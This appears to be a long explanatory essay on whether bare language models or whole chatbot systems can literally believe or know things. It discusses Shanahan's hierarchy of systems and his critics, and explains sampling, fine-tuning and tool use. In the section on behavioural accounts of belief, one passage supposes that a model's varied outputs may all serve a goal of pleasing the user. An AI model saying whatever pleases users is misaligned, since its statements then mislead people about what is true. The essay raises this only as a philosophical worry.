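# Bare Language Models, Embedded Dialogue Systems and the Ascription of Belief

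## What is the difference between a language model and the system people talk to?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such networks. These products also contain software that runs the network repeatedly, instructions that the user never sees, and often a search engine, a way to run programs and notes from earlier conversations. People often use "language model" for both the network and the product. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) begin their university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, by distinguishing the two senses: an agent that holds conversations and acts in the world, and a system that predicts the next word from the words before it.

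Using one term for both the model and the system does little harm until someone says that a chatbot believes or knows something, because it is then unclear which one they mean. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, therefore insisted on distinguishing them. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) holds that the whole system is a better candidate for belief than the model inside it.

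### What the model computes

The network works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed list. That list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The context window is the maximum number of tokens the network can process at once. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the limit was 400,000 tokens of input and output together. Text outside the window can affect the output only through what the network learned from it in training.

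*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers. A series of layers then revises each vector based on the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "deposit". The last layer produces one score for every token on the list, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The fixed numbers used in these calculations, often hundreds of billions of them, are the model's weights, also called parameters. Its activations are the numbers calculated along the way, which differ with every input. In symbols, the output is P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), the probability of each candidate for the next token given all the tokens so far.

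Take the input "The country south of Rwanda is". With invented figures, and treating each word as a single token, the output might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Range for the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 0.62 | 0.00–0.62 |
| a | 0.09 | 0.62–0.71 |
| called | 0.07 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Tanzania | 0.06 | 0.78–0.84 |
| the | 0.04 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Uganda | 0.02 | 0.88–0.90 |
| all other tokens together | 0.10 | 0.90–1.00 |

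The model's computation ends with the middle column. Separate software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. A draw of 0.35 yields "Burundi", for example, and 0.80 yields "Tanzania". This process is called sampling, and Keeling and Street compare it to a weighted lottery.

Many products adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, using a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, Burundi's share in the example rises from 62 to about 95 per cent and Tanzania's falls from 6 to about 1 per cent, assuming there are many "other" tokens and each is rare. How often a product gives the wrong country therefore depends partly on a setting outside the network.

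The weights come from training. An algorithm runs the network over trillions of tokens of text and, at each position, compares the network's probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48, if the text continues with "Burundi", and about 2.81 if it continues with "Tanzania". The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

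In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else. This inference mistakes the objective that shaped the network for a complete description of the result. Predicting text about Africa well, for example, might require inner states that track African geography. The training objective does not settle whether a trained network has such states, or whether they would amount to beliefs.

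### Building a chatbot around the model

Running a language model once produces only a list of probabilities. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes two loops that turn the model into something people can talk to. The inner loop samples a token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until it samples a special end marker. If it samples the wrong answer "Tanzania", the next run computes likely continuations of "The country south of Rwanda is Tanzania", because the loop itself has no step for checking earlier tokens. The outer loop waits for the user to type, adds the new message to the transcript and starts the inner loop again. In this simple design the network carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so the software has to supply the transcript each time. Both loops are ordinary programs that leave the model's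 weights unchanged.

The loops also do not guarantee a conversation. Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a question followed by its answer, with no sign of who is speaking, may not be a common pattern in written text, whereas a play script with named speakers is. Developers can use this pattern in a hidden prompt. In Shanahan's example, the prompt introduces a conversation between a human user and a knowledgeable AI agent named BOT, and gives two sample questions with BOT's answers. The user's real question comes next, followed by BOT's name and a colon, so that an answer is the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin likewise explain that prompting works because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers. Current products still include such a text, called a system prompt, which changes the model's input but not its weights.

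Post-training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective. According to Barolo, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this type, on roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People rank alternative responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

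Shanahan illustrates the effect of RLHF with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. Before fine-tuning, a model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. After fine-tuning, if raters were told to favour neutrality, the likely continuation is something like "well-known politician". Shanahan still considers the result a model of how human language is distributed, though a slightly skewed one. Millière and Buckner consider the change more significant, because fine-tuning optimises the network for functions beyond predicting text.

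A base model is a network that has had only its initial training in predicting text. It continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. When Barolo gave the same instruction to two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral, the base version continued it as a piece of text, while the fine-tuned version answered it. A bare model is the trained network without the surrounding software, whether or not anyone has fine-tuned it. Every base model is therefore a bare model, and so is a network that has been through RLHF, although it is no longer a base model. An embedded dialogue system is the complete working product, including its loops and prompts.

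Several other additions work by putting more text into the context window. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the window before the model runs. With tool use, the model's own output triggers the addition. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna, which past text cannot answer. A suitably trained model responds with a command in a fixed format, naming a weather function and the city. The application runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model then generates a reply from the enlarged text. Developers usually fine-tune a model to issue such commands reliably, so the skill lies partly in the weights, but running the tool does not change them. With persistent memory, the product saves notes and places them in the context window in later conversations. A chatbot may therefore address a user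 by name in June because of a note saved in March, even though its weights have not changed.

Image input is a different sort of addition because it adds new trained weights to the computation. A network that accepts only text tokens cannot take in a picture, so designers join it to an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into vectors, and train the combination on images paired with text. Flamingo, which Shanahan discusses, is one such system. The camera or upload button is still part of the system around the network.

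The boundary between a model and a system is partly a matter of convention. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary. They propose that the model consists of the system's trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. This excludes system prompts, temperature settings and retrieval databases, but includes a small set of extra weights trained and attached to a finished network. Safety filters are harder to classify because some are themselves trained networks. The image encoder is not on their list, but it fits the definition. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act similarly treats a model as needing further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

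AI companies have changed their documentation as their products have changed. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. The distinction between model and system can also matter in court. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It blamed them and not the underlying model, reasoning that components they had added had elicited the material.

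### Belief, knowledge and literal ascription

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. This requires neither doubt nor deliberation. People believe that they have heads, even while thinking about something else. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) write in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true, as when a person walks to the fridge because they think there is beer in it. Philosophers have long disputed whether belief consists in such dispositions or in inner states that produce them, and the answer bears heavily on whether machines have beliefs.

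Knowledge requires truth, and most philosophers hold that it also requires belief. A true belief may still fall short of knowledge. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a man flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. Even a true belief held for good reasons may not be knowledge. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk towards it and happen to find real water there under a rock. No exact analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, but "true belief that is not right by luck" is a useful approximation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* shows wide support for excluding luck, from Bertrand Russell in 1912 to textbooks of recent decades.

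When a chatbot prints that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the sentence is true. It expresses knowledge only if there is also a belief behind it and that belief is right by more than chance. Choosing the word by a random draw does not necessarily make the answer right by chance in the sense that matters. In the invented example, "Burundi" had a 62 per cent probability of being drawn, and a real model would give it such a probability because it was trained on a large amount of text by people who mostly had their geography right.

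Finally, the claim that a machine believes something can be meant loosely or literally. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, which Shanahan calls harmless shorthand for processes whose details nobody cares about. They don't take the claim seriously enough to try reasoning with the phone. A literal ascription uses "believes" in the sense it has for a person, and is false if the machine has no beliefs.

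Keeling and Street argue that researchers who report how confident a model is in some claim usually mean it literally. They argue against two readings that avoid mental terms. The first is that the reports describe next-token probabilities, but researchers credit models with confidence about the world, not just about which token follows which. The second is that the reports describe useful numbers extracted from a model, regardless of what underlies them. But many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states and warn that a model could produce sensible confidence figures just by imitating a person with good judgment. That warning makes sense only if the figures are meant to reflect some state of the model itself. The argument concerns what researchers mean and does not establish that they are correct. Keeling and Street regard the evidence that models have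 any degrees of confidence at all as inconclusive.

Shanahan uses "literally" in a more modest sense. In the 2024 note he explains that when he denies that a language model literally has beliefs, he is making a point about words, namely that it is not always appropriate to speak of belief in connection with the model's output, even where it would be if a person had said the same thing. On this reading the question is one of degree, since a system can call for more or fewer caveats.

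Do the additions that turn a bare model into an embedded dialogue system bring it closer to literally believing and knowing things, or do they only make it more convenient to talk as if it does? If they bring it closer, which additions matter most?

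## Why might the whole system believe something when the model inside it does not?

Shanahan starts with two conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, the imaginary chatbot with the hidden prompt, and gets the same answer. She might then say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

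Bob understands that a person asked the question and that his reply will affect what she believes. He can check whether the reply is true by looking for himself, consulting a book or Wikipedia, asking somebody better informed or arguing it out with friends. These standards are independent of Bob, and he can be wrong by them. BOT is a language model with a prompt and two loops. On Shanahan's account, it does not intend to tell anyone anything, because it does not know in any meaningful sense that someone is at the other end. To decide whether BOT nonetheless has beliefs, Shanahan considers the model and the system separately.

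### The argument about the bare model

Shanahan argues that, at bottom, a bare model only predicts sequences. Some of those sequences are statements, but statements are special only to the people who wrote the training text or who read the output. He compares three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" calls for the name of a real man. "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" calls for "the Shire", a place in a novel. "Twinkle twinkle" calls for "little star", and the only fact involved is that those words occur in a rhyme. The model performs the same operation all three times, although a human reader relates each answer to truth in a different way.

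Shanahan is willing to allow that the model knows which words usually follow which, but he denies that this amounts to knowing any geography. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who made this term famous, gave the example of a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. Shanahan's example is a nursery rhyme. A person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state anything.

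Shanahan then considers the objection that training might have produced inner mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, since neural networks can approximate any computable function and such mechanisms would help with prediction. He answers that no such mechanism could respond to whether the predicted words are true, because the model has no access to an outside reality to check its words against, and no other speakers to agree or disagree with.

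Shanahan accepts that a bare language model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and that it may even contain everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia records. But he thinks that saying the model knows something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda.

### Two verdicts and a ladder

A general condition underlies these points. Shanahan writes that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless its holder has a background ability to update beliefs appropriately on evidence from that world. This is a condition for having any beliefs at all, so even if BOT's answer about Burundi were correct and based on excellent training text, that would not help BOT meet it.

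A bare model is the wrong kind of thing to meet the condition, so talk of its beliefs is confused, but a complete dialogue system might meet it, so it at least makes sense to say that such a system has beliefs. A system as simple as BOT still doesn't have them. It cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, because it does not inhabit the world in which they use them. In the version of the article published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2024, Shanahan added that calling such a system a real believer would imply that it answers to external reality, which an exchange of text with a user cannot provide.

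The 2022 paper also considers systems that consult Wikipedia, take in images or control robots. In the clarifying note of November 2024, Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy, with the bare model at the bottom. The simple chatbot comes next, since its loops make it something that behaves. Above it are systems that accept images, then systems that can also act in other ways, such as fetching web pages or running Python code. At the top are systems with a camera and a body, either a robot or an avatar in a simulated world. With each step up, he says, people can speak of belief with fewer caveats.

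The hierarchy measures how close a system comes to what Shanahan calls the original home of the word "belief". People use the word to make sense of creatures whose words and actions change when they find something out. In Shanahan's example, one person asks another whether a pot is full of water, and the other walks over, looks inside and reports back. A simple chatbot can produce sentences about the pot but can't look inside it.

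Shanahan wrote the note because readers had taken him for a reductionist, someone who holds that a chatbot is just a token predictor and therefore cannot believe anything. He rejects that position and says his claim is about the appropriate use of words. He had already made a similar point in a footnote to the 2022 paper, where he explains that asking whether X "really" has Y means asking whether we would still want to use the word Y once we knew more about X. In *Large Language Models*, an online overview of his work, he adds that the inability to find things out is not inherent and that developers could overcome it.

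The 2024 note also gives a different reason for denying that the bare model has beliefs. The 2022 objection was that ascribing belief to the model is a category mistake and that the model is insensitive to truth. The newer objection is that the model is passive, whereas belief is bound up with behaviour, so applying the word to a model takes it uncomfortably far from its ordinary use. This objection is milder, and a reader can accept it while rejecting the earlier one. It does make the ascription of belief depend heavily on the inner loop, which is only a short program. This is less strange than it sounds if the claim is about how we use the word, since nobody needs to predict or explain the behaviour of a file of weights sitting on a disk.

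The two texts agree less about systems at the top of the ladder. In 2022 Shanahan concluded that people should be just as cautious about robots built on language models as about systems without bodies. The robots he had in mind used language in very limited ways, which may explain the difference. It also means that a system's place on the ladder depends on how it uses its body, not just on whether it has one.

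### Does the nursery rhyme prove a general point?

The rhyme shows that knowing the next word and knowing a fact are different things, because "twinkle twinkle little" is not a statement and so there is no fact to know. The Burundi example does involve a fact, so the rhyme is little help in deciding that case.

Two things can be different even when one depends on the other. Predicting which answers a teacher will mark as correct is different from knowing the answers, but the usual way to predict the marks is to know the answers. A quiz contestant who has to complete "The country to the south of Rwanda is" finds the next word because she knows some geography, whereas she finds the next word of a rhyme from memory. The example doesn't show whether a particular network also uses different means for these two tasks.

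The comparison between Neil Armstrong and Frodo has a similar gap, because text about real people differs from text about fictional ones. Articles about Armstrong mention NASA and his date of death, while articles about Frodo mention Tolkien and the film adaptations. Training a network only to predict words therefore still rewards it for treating the two differently, although it may do so without representing Armstrong as real.

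The encyclopedia is a better comparison because it stores many truths without believing any of them. But it cannot combine two articles to answer a question that neither covers, or decide whether to accept a bet. Once software runs a language model in a loop, the model does such things with some consistency. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, predicts how highly capable models respond to 16 different prompts about the same case. An interpretationist, who ascribes beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour well enough, would see a large difference between the model and the encyclopedia.

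Some philosophers still defend a more general form of the category-mistake charge. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Ryle's term to the hope that a rich enough inner model of the world would give a machine's words their meaning. It argues that a representation gets its content from its role in a practice of making and defending claims, and that meaning stays on the human side of the exchange. On this view the mistake is conceptual, so no experiment could reveal or remove it. If this is right, it supports Shanahan's verdict on the bare model but threatens part of his ladder, because the paper also directs the charge at extended systems. Adding a world model to a chatbot would not give its words meaning. Shanahan can reply that his ladder rests on what a system does in a shared world, not on inner representations.

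### Is insensitivity to truth an empirical claim?

Shanahan's statement that the mechanisms "cannot" be sensitive to truth has two possible meanings, and it needs a different defence on each.

The claim that a bare language model is not sensitive to truth can be tested if it is read as a claim about mechanisms. A network would be sensitive to truth in this sense if some inner state differed between true and false statements and affected the output. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote Shanahan's remark about sequence prediction and reply that he infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. They point out that evolution selected human beings for reproducing, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful. Tracking truth might be useful for predicting text too. Millière and Buckner call this error the redescription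 fallacy.

Herrmann and Levinstein also specify that researchers would need to find a network that internally tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag in working out what to say. Researchers can look for such a tag with a probe, a separate small model that receives a network's activations but not the prompt. Probes have already recovered grammatical features of sentences and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no such tag for truth, in which case they think describing the models as having beliefs would not be very useful. Researchers have reported candidates, known as truth directions, and nobody can rule these out in advance by pointing to the training objective.

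The other meaning is conceptual. A thermometer sealed in a box may still show the right temperature, but it no longer responds to the weather. Shanahan may be saying that a bare model's inner states, however well they match the facts, likewise do not respond to them. The surrounding text favours this reading, since immediately after the encyclopedia comparison he calls the lack of access to external reality "the real issue", whatever properties may have emerged in training. No probe could refute the claim on this reading, but it is then a thesis about what sensitivity to truth requires rather than an engineering fact about prediction, and it needs its own argument.

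An isolated person is a difficult case for that argument. A geographer confined for life to a room without books or visitors would have no access to evidence about Africa, but she would still believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. She meets Shanahan's condition, which requires only a background ability to revise beliefs in light of evidence, because she would change her view if someone showed her a new map. The comparison therefore depends on whether a bare model lacks only the opportunity to use this ability or lacks the ability as well. New text in the context window does change a model's predictions, often in the way that new evidence should, but it does not change the weights, which hold most of what the model learned.

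### Is a language model just a next-token predictor?

The words "all it does" drew the most direct criticism. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote Shanahan as an explicit example of the view they reject. They argue that if the aim is to describe a network at the lowest level, there is no reason to stop at tokens. The computation is linear algebra, so one could say that the network merely crunches numbers. They think it is more than a number cruncher because developers optimised it to predict tokens. By the same reasoning, it becomes more than a token predictor once developers optimise it to answer questions and give advice.

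A new use changes what a thing is for if its makers also redesign it for that use, but not otherwise. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its formula has stayed largely the same, so the three philosophers conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They place language models with Play-Doh because developers redesign them through fine-tuning and RLHF.

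This argument applies to fewer systems than the paper's title suggests. A base model that answers questions only because of a clever prompt is closer to WD-40, because nobody optimised the model for that use. BOT seems to be such a case, since its conversational manner comes from a prompt. The argument is stronger for models trained with RLHF, although Shanahan thinks RLHF changes them only slightly.

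Another argument is that token prediction cannot explain why a model is good at some subjects and bad at others. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, yet the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and bad on whisking eggs. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. Biologists found that they also needed to describe whole organisms, because organisms interact with their environment and thrive or die. Similarly, Grzankowski et al. argue that token prediction assembles a paragraph one piece at a time, while the paragraph's structure comes from a network of associations that the model has learned.

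None of this shows that a language model has beliefs, and the paper sets aside whether models grasp meaning. A pocket calculator does more than switch currents, but few people think it has beliefs about arithmetic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) address belief more directly in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that explaining a chatbot's output by token prediction makes an explanation by belief superfluous only if the two compete and the token-prediction explanation is better. A neuroscientist could describe Bob's answer entirely in terms of his neurons, and most people would not conclude that Bob has no beliefs. Anyone who draws that conclusion about a chatbot has to explain how the two cases differ. They also observe that "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do next.

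Their argument does not defend every ascription of a mental state. When a chatbot reports having experiences, they accept that its training on human reports of experience may completely explain the report, and may be a real rival to the explanation that it has experiences. They think belief requires less than experience does, and that ordinary practice gives some reason to ascribe it until contrary evidence turns up.

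Shanahan concedes most of this in the 2024 note, where he cites the criticism and regrets some of his wording. He would now say that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it, and he did not mean to rule out calling models intelligent. He can therefore no longer argue that a model lacks beliefs because it predicts tokens. He has to rely on the claim that neither the model nor the simple chatbot engages with the world in the way that talk of belief presupposes.

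### The case that a chatbot needs nothing more

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, dispute that claim. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans, and that it needs no body or senses to be one. They start from the ordinary observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then argue that anything that reliably answers varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They present these as reasonable inferences that don't depend on any particular theory of the mind.

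The system they describe is a product that has been through RLHF and holds conversations, so they disagree with Shanahan mainly about the second step of his ladder. Watching ChatGPT answer a question does not show whether the beliefs, if there are any, belong to the model alone.

The argument depends mostly on its opening observation. Shanahan agrees that Alice may casually say that BOT knew the answer, but denies that "knew" has its full sense here. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say such things are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. The usual sceptical argument is that ChatGPT cannot talk about Paris because it lacks the connection to the world that doing so requires. Cappelen and Dever argue instead that ChatGPT plainly does talk about Paris, so it must have whatever connection that requires. Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on which starting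 premise is more secure. In support of theirs, Cappelen and Dever cite hundreds of millions of users and billions of conversations, which they consider far better evidence than any philosophical theory of reference.

The number of users who attribute knowledge to these systems may add less support than claimed. People learned to use "knows" and "understands" with other people, who can look, doubt and check as well as answer questions. If everyone applies the same habit to a system in which answering does not come with those other abilities, a billion judgments may share a single source of error. Shanahan uses his story about Alice to ask whether such a judgment survives a closer look at BOT, and repeating the judgment does not answer that question. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues' more cautious position, that ordinary practice is evidence but other evidence can defeat it, is easier to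 defend.

Cappelen and Dever are stronger when they reply to particular objections. They first address the claim that a chatbot does not inhabit our world. As they say, this is literally false, since computers are physical objects and there is only one world. They acknowledge that Shanahan meant something else, but warn against replacing the literal reading with a list of typically human activities. Many people cannot walk or speak aloud, yet have beliefs. Corporations act and bear responsibility although they are scattered in space. Most religious believers attribute thoughts to a god without a body. These cases count against any requirement for a particular kind of body. They are less effective against the pot example, because a person who cannot walk over to the pot can usually find out about it in some other way.

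The objection about evidence gets two replies. Many people are dogmatic and fail to update their beliefs appropriately, yet they still have beliefs. And ChatGPT does update. Cappelen and Dever told it about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue marble, from which they had drawn one at random. It was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. They then said that the marble was small, and its confidence fell to zero. (Asked for the colour, it said only that blue was "highly likely", which they put down to undue caution.)

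Shanahan has an answer to each reply. His condition requires a background ability, which even a dogmatic person shows by revising plenty of beliefs every day, such as whether it's raining or where the keys are. The marble conversation shows that ChatGPT can draw the right conclusion from a premise. But its answers would have been equally good if there had been no bag, and it had no way to find out whether there was one. His condition concerns evidence from the world, and the test doesn't show how the system would respond if the world contradicted the user's words.

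Cappelen and Dever anticipate this complaint and argue that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. Text carries information from the world to the chatbot, just as eyes and ears carry it to a person, and neither route is direct. They draw on externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that a speaker's words can refer to things through a chain of causes and other speakers, even if the speaker could not pick those things out. They can write about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there, and people today can refer to Plato without having met him. On their view, the training text, which people wrote about real objects and events, connects ChatGPT to those objects in much the same way.

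This is persuasive for a fact like the position of Burundi. Bob has probably never stood on the border. He relies on maps, teachers and books, so an objection that dismissed testimony would also rule out most of what he knows. Shanahan's best reply is again that Bob relies on books against the background of a life in which he has compared many reports with what he saw and learned that people can be wrong, whereas a simple chatbot has only had reports.

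Cappelen and Dever deny that this difference is important. They say that someone who doubts one piece of testimony can seek more testimony, and that doubts about testimony in general are no worse than doubts about the senses in general. On their view, the demand that a system compare its evidence with the world itself is either trivial, if it means taking another look, or impossible, if it means having evidence that isn't evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty, but the pot example only tests whether the system can take another look when it has reason to. The simple chatbot has to wait for whatever the user types next.

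They also consider whether a chatbot's beliefs could be justified, as knowledge seems to require. They admit it would be too simple to say that ChatGPT was told in its training text that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, because it did not yet understand English during training. They suggest instead that the inclination to continue a text in a certain way may itself serve as evidence for the system. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical because it strikes them as wrong, a reaction they developed through long exposure to the language. ChatGPT's inclinations also come from long exposure, so perhaps they are its way of seeing what the world is like. They also propose, as a rough model, that ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it.

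A language model is strongly inclined to continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and to send Frodo back to the Shire. If such inclinations were enough for belief, it would be hard to say why these are not beliefs about stars and hobbits. Cappelen and Dever need a way to distinguish asserting from reciting and storytelling. A chatbot that answers questions under its own name, and retracts answers when users correct it, gives them more to base that distinction on than a bare model does, so their own account gives them some reason to consider the system around the model.

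There is still dispute over how much engagement with the world the word "belief" requires. Storrs-Fox's *Write Up* reports that two commentators pressed this point when Shanahan spoke in Oxford in October 2024. The philosopher Anita Avramides asked him to say more about what chatbots lack, since otherwise nobody could judge whether a future system had acquired it. The computer scientist Rahul Santhanam suggested that a language model might really know things, just as a chess computer really plays chess and can know the best move. The chess comparison suits some subjects better than others. A chess program's position is the whole game, so the program has nothing else to inspect. The same may be true of a chatbot working on a proof, but it isn't true in the case of the pot.

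The pot example also suggests an answer to Avramides, though one that depends less on human-like abilities than Shanahan's wording implies. The simple chatbot has no way to find out something that no one has told it and change what it says as a result. Legs and eyes would provide one way, but so would a program that reads a water-level sensor in the pot, which needs neither a camera nor a body. Systems therefore need not take the steps of the ladder in order. A text-only system that can run searches has skipped the step for images, while one that accepts photographs may still depend on a user to choose them. Many current products can both run searches and accept photographs, so the simple chatbot that Shanahan and his critics mostly argue about is no longer the system that most people use.

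## Does a model with no additions already have beliefs?

Cappelen and Dever reached their verdict on ChatGPT without relying on any theory of belief. Most other philosophers who take up the question start from an account of what belief is and ask whether a language model fits it. Their verdicts differ partly because some look at behaviour and others at inner states. A bare model does nothing until software runs it in a loop, so verdicts based on behaviour apply to a model running in that loop, without search, images or memory. By contrast, the network has inner states whenever it processes text.

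### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They require neither consciousness nor any particular kind of inner state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three tests of a good explanation. Its predictions should be accurate, they should cover a wide range of circumstances that people can specify independently, and they should be easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, since nobody can specify independently when the apple has this desire. A woman's desire for coffee explains well why she buys it, because it lets her friends predict that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.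 Predictions from atomic physics would be more accurate, but her friends could not do the calculation.

People can be wrong about whether beliefs explain a system's behavior well. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it has beliefs, but Lederman and Mahowald think that treating it as a lookup table explains its replies better, including its mistakes. They think beliefs do help explain modern language models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for facts about Lu, it may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of that answer would have to cover the training data and the weights. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history is much quicker and predicts much of the same output.

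Even an invented answer can fit this pattern. If the model states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can attribute that belief to it and predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, attributing the belief would help us predict very little, and if this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs. On this view, whether a model has beliefs therefore depends on how consistent its answers are. Researchers can measure this, as Smolin and Wilder did with their 16 prompts.

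Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more hesitant. They argue that producing text is not too limited to count as action, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after playing the responder. This looks like the behaviour of something that has learned how the responder sees the game.

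Slight changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the case for belief. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the varied outputs may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. But if a model says whatever will please users, its statements about Burundi are poor evidence of what it believes about Burundi, and much less of its behaviour is left for that belief to explain.

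Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have certain dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, is disposed to walk there to get one. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to think and feel, so this person will also tend to conclude that there is something to offer a guest, and to feel surprise if the fridge is empty. Schwitzgebel allows that a person with only some of the relevant dispositions may be in between believing and not believing.

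A text-only model looks like such a case. It is disposed to write that Burundi is south of Rwanda, to draw conclusions from this and perhaps to correct a user who denies it. But it is not disposed to drive south from Rwanda to get there, and nobody knows whether it can be surprised. Dispositionalism therefore gives some theoretical support to Shanahan's practice of attaching more or fewer caveats to talk of belief.

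### Could a library do the same?

The interpretationist case is weaker if another explanation accounts for a model's output equally well. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed one such explanation, that language models are a cultural technology which, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, and add that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words can still have meaning, but only in the way that the words on a photocopy do. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because a causal chain leads back to an author who wrote about him. It would still refer to him if the page had blown into a faulty copier by accident.

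Unlike photocopiers, language models also write new sentences. To show that new sentences can inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words come from meaningful text, and the program reliably preserves the structure that makes the sentence intelligible. A program that drew every word at random could also print a sentence about Shakespeare, but only by chance, as wind might blow sand into the shape of letters. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are closer to the name-swapping program. They produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

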